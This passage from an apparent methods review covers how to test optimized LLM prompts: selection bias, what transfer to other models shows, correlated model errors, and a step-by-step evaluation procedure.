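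TextGrad was also a fairly weak baseline. DSPy's prompts scored higher than one of the three transferred sets and about the same as another. For a benchmark on reading text in photographs, one of TextGrad's prompts included an instruction to ignore any text that the model could not verify by visual inspection. The study reports no score for an unoptimized prompt, so readers cannot calculate how much the transferred prompts improved on one.

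### Selection bias

A search can appear to succeed even if it has found nothing. Suppose an optimizer proposes 200 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each one on 100 questions. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of the 200 scores will on average be about 2.75 standard errors above 60%, or about 73%, an apparent gain of 13 points.

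In practice, all the prompts face the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. An easy set of questions raises every prompt's score, including the baseline's, so it doesn't make one prompt look better than another. Only questions that some prompts get right and others get wrong can do that. If any two prompts differ in this way on a share d of the n questions, the winner's average lead from chance is about

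c · √( d / 2n )

where c is 2.75 for 200 prompts and 1.87 for 20. Independent prompts with 60% accuracy differ on 48% of the questions, which gives the 13 points above. Real prompts often differ much less. When the researchers behind *Surrogate Fidelity* gave models prompts optimized for other models, 90.4% of the answers stayed the same. The next table uses the formula to compare independent prompts with prompts that differ on 10% of the questions.

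| Questions and prompts | Best of 20 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, independent prompts | 9 points | 13 points |
| 100 questions, prompts differ on 10% | 4 points | 6 points |
| 400 questions, independent prompts | 5 points | 7 points |
| 400 questions, prompts differ on 10% | 2 points | 3 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect for image classifiers. Because the classifiers make similar predictions, researchers can reuse a test set for longer before they overfit to it. Using more examples also helps, but *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) proves that this kind of bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

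Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the bias in prompts for detecting toxic comments. They scored each prompt by its lowest accuracy across eight identity groups. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points. To estimate the gain from luck alone, they resampled the test comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that none had a real advantage, and recorded the largest gain each time. These gains averaged 2.7 points, so the winning prompt gained less than expected from chance.

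In Giummarra and colleagues' study, choosing the highest-scoring of nine equally good prompts on 100 questions would typically have produced an apparent gain of 2.6 points by chance. One edit in their experiments scored 0.8 points higher on the questions used for selection but 6.2 points lower on the test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared predicted with observed inflation in four settings: 9.0 points with 5.5, 0.9 with 0.7, 7.7 with 6.6, and 1.9 with 2.4. Its statistical model was least accurate for a validation set of only 16 questions, where several prompts tied for first place.

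The remedy is to score the winning prompt on fresh questions. In the invented example, its score would fall back to about 60%, because its earlier luck wouldn't repeat. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that fresh questions serve a different purpose here than a test set does in ordinary training. The choice of prompt depended on the old questions, though the frozen model learned nothing from them. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to select them and 5.2 on unseen ones.

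Testing on a new model does not remove the need for new questions, because luck on the old questions can carry over to the new model. This risk also affected the chess matrix. If the correlation between the two models' lucky gains is 0.4, a 6-point lead that came entirely from luck would appear as a gain of about 2.4 points on the recipient.

Luck can't easily explain a large loss on another model. In Marchenko and Somov's study, four of the optimized prompts significantly improved the source model's accuracy on the group it had handled worst. None of these gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. One prompt significantly lowered accuracy on both models, and another did so on GPT-4o-mini. Marchenko and Somov point out that a lucky gain should shrink toward zero on another model rather than become a significant loss, so these two prompts were probably fitted to the source model.

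### What a successful transfer is evidence for

Suppose a prompt also raises the score on a recipient model. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this result on the odds that the prompt is a general improvement:

odds after = odds before × P(transfer | general improvement) / P(transfer | something else)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a larger one favors a general improvement.

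Suppose a general improvement raises the recipient model's score 80% of the time, since even a good prompt can fail when the recipient has no room to improve. Suppose also that the only other explanation for a higher score is that the prompt fits something specific to the target model, and that such prompts raise the recipient's score 20% of the time. A higher score is then four times as likely if the prompt is a general improvement. Someone who started with even odds should be 80% confident that it is one after seeing the recipient's score rise.

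The visual-prompt study relies on this reasoning, which works as long as quirks rarely transfer. Batorski and colleagues provide some support for that assumption. Most of the irrelevant prompts they found for OLMo-3-7B worked poorly on other models and benchmarks. The main exception was transfer between two sets of math problems.

But an exploit can transfer as reliably as a general improvement if both tests have the same weakness. This possibility weakens the evidence, as these invented figures show.

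| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of transfer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | 40% | 80% | 57% |
| Target-specific fit | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| Exploit of a shared weakness | 20% | 80% | 29% |

The likelihood ratio for a general improvement against all other explanations is now 2 instead of 4. The successful transfer has made target-specific fit much less likely but an exploit more likely.

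Testing on more recipient models helps only if they add new information. Two unrelated recipients give a likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 = 16 against target-specific fit, while two nearly identical ones give little more than 4. If a recipient shares many of the source model's quirks, target-specific fit might transfer 60% of the time, which lowers the ratio for that recipient from 4 to 1.3. The ratio against an exploit of a flaw in the scorer stays at 1 however many models the tester adds.

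### How independent the recipients are

Two models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web pages. One may also have learned from the other's outputs through distillation and picked up its mistakes and habits. A prompt that corrects one of those habits may then help both models, even though most other models don't need the correction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for a Llama vision model and the related text-only model. It was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Choosing recipient models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. More accurate models also tended to have more errors in common.

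*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the choices. All 37 models picked the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others. Some of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key, and testing another model would not reveal them.

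Agreement on answers can make models look more alike than they are. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models on true-or-false questions about short passages. It measured how strongly each model preferred "true" to "false", and how much deleting each sentence of the input, one at a time, changed that preference. For each pair of models, it then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's results that the other's results explain.

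The median r² was 0.718 for the preferences, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the gap between the first two figures. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the input.

Much of it is explained by how the preferences were pooled, though. If two models can usually tell true from false, their preferences will correlate strongly across a mixture of true and false cases. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", r² was 0.498 for the preferences and 0.428 for the deletions. Among the other questions, it was 0.407 for the preferences and 0.429 for the deletions. Models that agree on the answer may thus differ nearly as much in confidence as in which sentences influence them.

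The study's transfer matrix shows an average loss of 1.4 points for GEPA's prompts on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another. On this task, at least, a prompt's success on its source model is a poor reason to expect it to help other models.

The researchers also gave all eleven models the same ten alternative prompts. The models' preferences became more similar, with the average r² rising from 0.385 to 0.480. But the changes the prompts caused in one model were almost unrelated to the changes in another, with an average r² of 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had very similar preferences (r² = 0.840), yet the prompts changed those preferences in largely unrelated ways (r² = 0.095).

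Models share many wrong answers, so they are poor checks on each other when the answer key or the benchmark is at fault. They differ more in how they respond to a change of prompt, so a second model may be more useful than their similar answers suggest for checking whether a prompt's gains are specific to the target model. The evidence for this comes only from tasks with a few fixed answers, and prompts for longer writing might behave differently.

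### Transfer between small and large models

Someone with a limited budget may want to run the search on a small model and use the resulting prompt on a large one. Earlier results conflict on whether this is a good idea. The film-review prompts seemed to support it and the evil twins to count against it, but neither pattern was clear when compared with the recipient models' own prompts.

Later studies don't settle the matter. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generates instructions that describe a strategy for a whole task. *WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to write instructions for a much larger one. *Allspark* (2026) studies a related setting in which a weaker and a stronger model take turns writing the reasoning. The table compares their results with those of two studies from earlier sections.

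| Study | Source and recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategy-Induct* | GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Gains of 7.9, 5.3 and 4.0 points |
| Ge and colleagues | Small trained model to a much larger one | The larger model improved |
| *Allspark* | Weaker model to a stronger one | Losses without special training; with it, no clear change in math and a gain in reasoning |
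| Lesort and colleagues | Jev 1.13 to DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chess puzzles solved rose from 14.5% to 17.6% |
| *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* | Six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters | No consistent effect of the source model's size |

*Strategy-Induct* suggests that smaller models gain more because they depend more on explicit guidance, but they could also gain more because they have more room to improve. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points from its own prompts, 4.6 from Mistral Large 2's and 5.6 from Gemini 2.0 Pro's, so a model's own prompts aren't always the best ones for it.

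In *Allspark*, the benefit depended on the weaker model's training, since text from an untrained model of the same size lowered the stronger model's accuracy. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* suggests that the amount of text affects whether a prompt transfers. Its method deletes parts of a worked example as long as the source model still produces the same output. At the lowest randomness setting, the example shortened on Qwen-2.5-32B had about 63 tokens and worked on none of the five other models. At a higher setting, the version shortened on the same model had about 97 tokens and worked on all five, with an average accuracy of 93.4%. The experiment used only two test inputs, but it shows that how well a prompt transfers can change completely even when the source model's size doesn't.

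There is no good reason yet to prefer moving prompts from smaller models to larger ones or the reverse. Most of these comparisons change the model family, the training of the model that writes the prompt, or the prompt's length along with model size. A cleaner test would use models of several sizes from one family, move prompts of similar length in both directions, and compare each result with that of a prompt optimized on the receiving model.

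### A procedure for testing an optimized prompt

Each of the following steps guards against a particular error:

1. Test the winning prompt on fresh questions. This catches selection bias. If two prompts differ on 10% of the questions, it takes about 1,000 questions to bring the standard error of their difference down to one point. The optimizer must not see these questions at all. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimizer received feedback on the test examples and 73.4% when it didn't.

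2. Choose recipients that are as unrelated as possible to the source and to each other. This catches quirks that belong to a whole family of models. Company names are only a rough guide, so it helps to check how often the models give the same wrong answers.

3. Measure each recipient's own baseline on the same questions. Otherwise, a strong recipient can make a useless prompt look good. The tester should also record which answers change. On one legal test of 49 questions in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, accuracy changed by a single question, but eight answers had become right and nine had become wrong.

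4. Optimize another prompt directly on the recipient, with the same method and budget. This shows whether a small transferred gain is due to poor fit or a lack of headroom. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, found prompts that raised DeepSeek-V3's average on five reasoning tasks by 16.7 points. The same prompts raised GPT-4.1's by only 5.9. GPT-4.1 had plenty of room to improve, since prompts optimized on it directly gained 19.5 points. On a task about geometric shapes, DeepSeek's prompt raised GPT-4.1 from 43.0% to 52.0%, while its own prompt raised it to 94.5%. Shi and colleagues report the best test result among several finalists, so the gains from direct optimization are probably somewhat inflated, but hardly by enough to explain that difference.

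5. Include an ordinary, well-written prompt from someone who hasn't seen the optimized one. This catches gains that any careful instruction would have produced. Simple edits can serve as further controls. Marchenko and Somov wrote eleven versions of their starting prompt that changed only how strictly to judge unclear cases, which showed how far that change alone could move the scores.

6. Score the answers again with a method that lacks the suspected flaw of the original scorer. This catches exploits, which every other step can miss.

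7. Repeat the whole search several times on each source model. This catches conclusions that depend on one lucky or unlucky run. In the visual-prompt study, three runs of the optimizer OPRO on chart questions averaged 25.1% accuracy with a standard deviation of 28.4 points. If prompts from repeated searches on one model differ as much as prompts from different models, the tester can't attribute the differences to the source model.

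Suppose a recipient model scores 60% with its baseline prompt, 64% with an ordinary, carefully written prompt, 67% with a prompt optimized on the source model, and 72% with a prompt optimized on the recipient itself. The transferred prompt gains 7 points over the baseline, but careful writing alone would have gained 4, and a search on the recipient would have added 5 more. If repeated searches on the source model produce prompts that score anywhere from 62% to 72% on the recipient, these differences are weak evidence about the source model. If people who compare the answers without knowing which prompt produced them find no improvement over the baseline, the 7 points probably come from an exploit, even if the prompt raises the score on every model tested.
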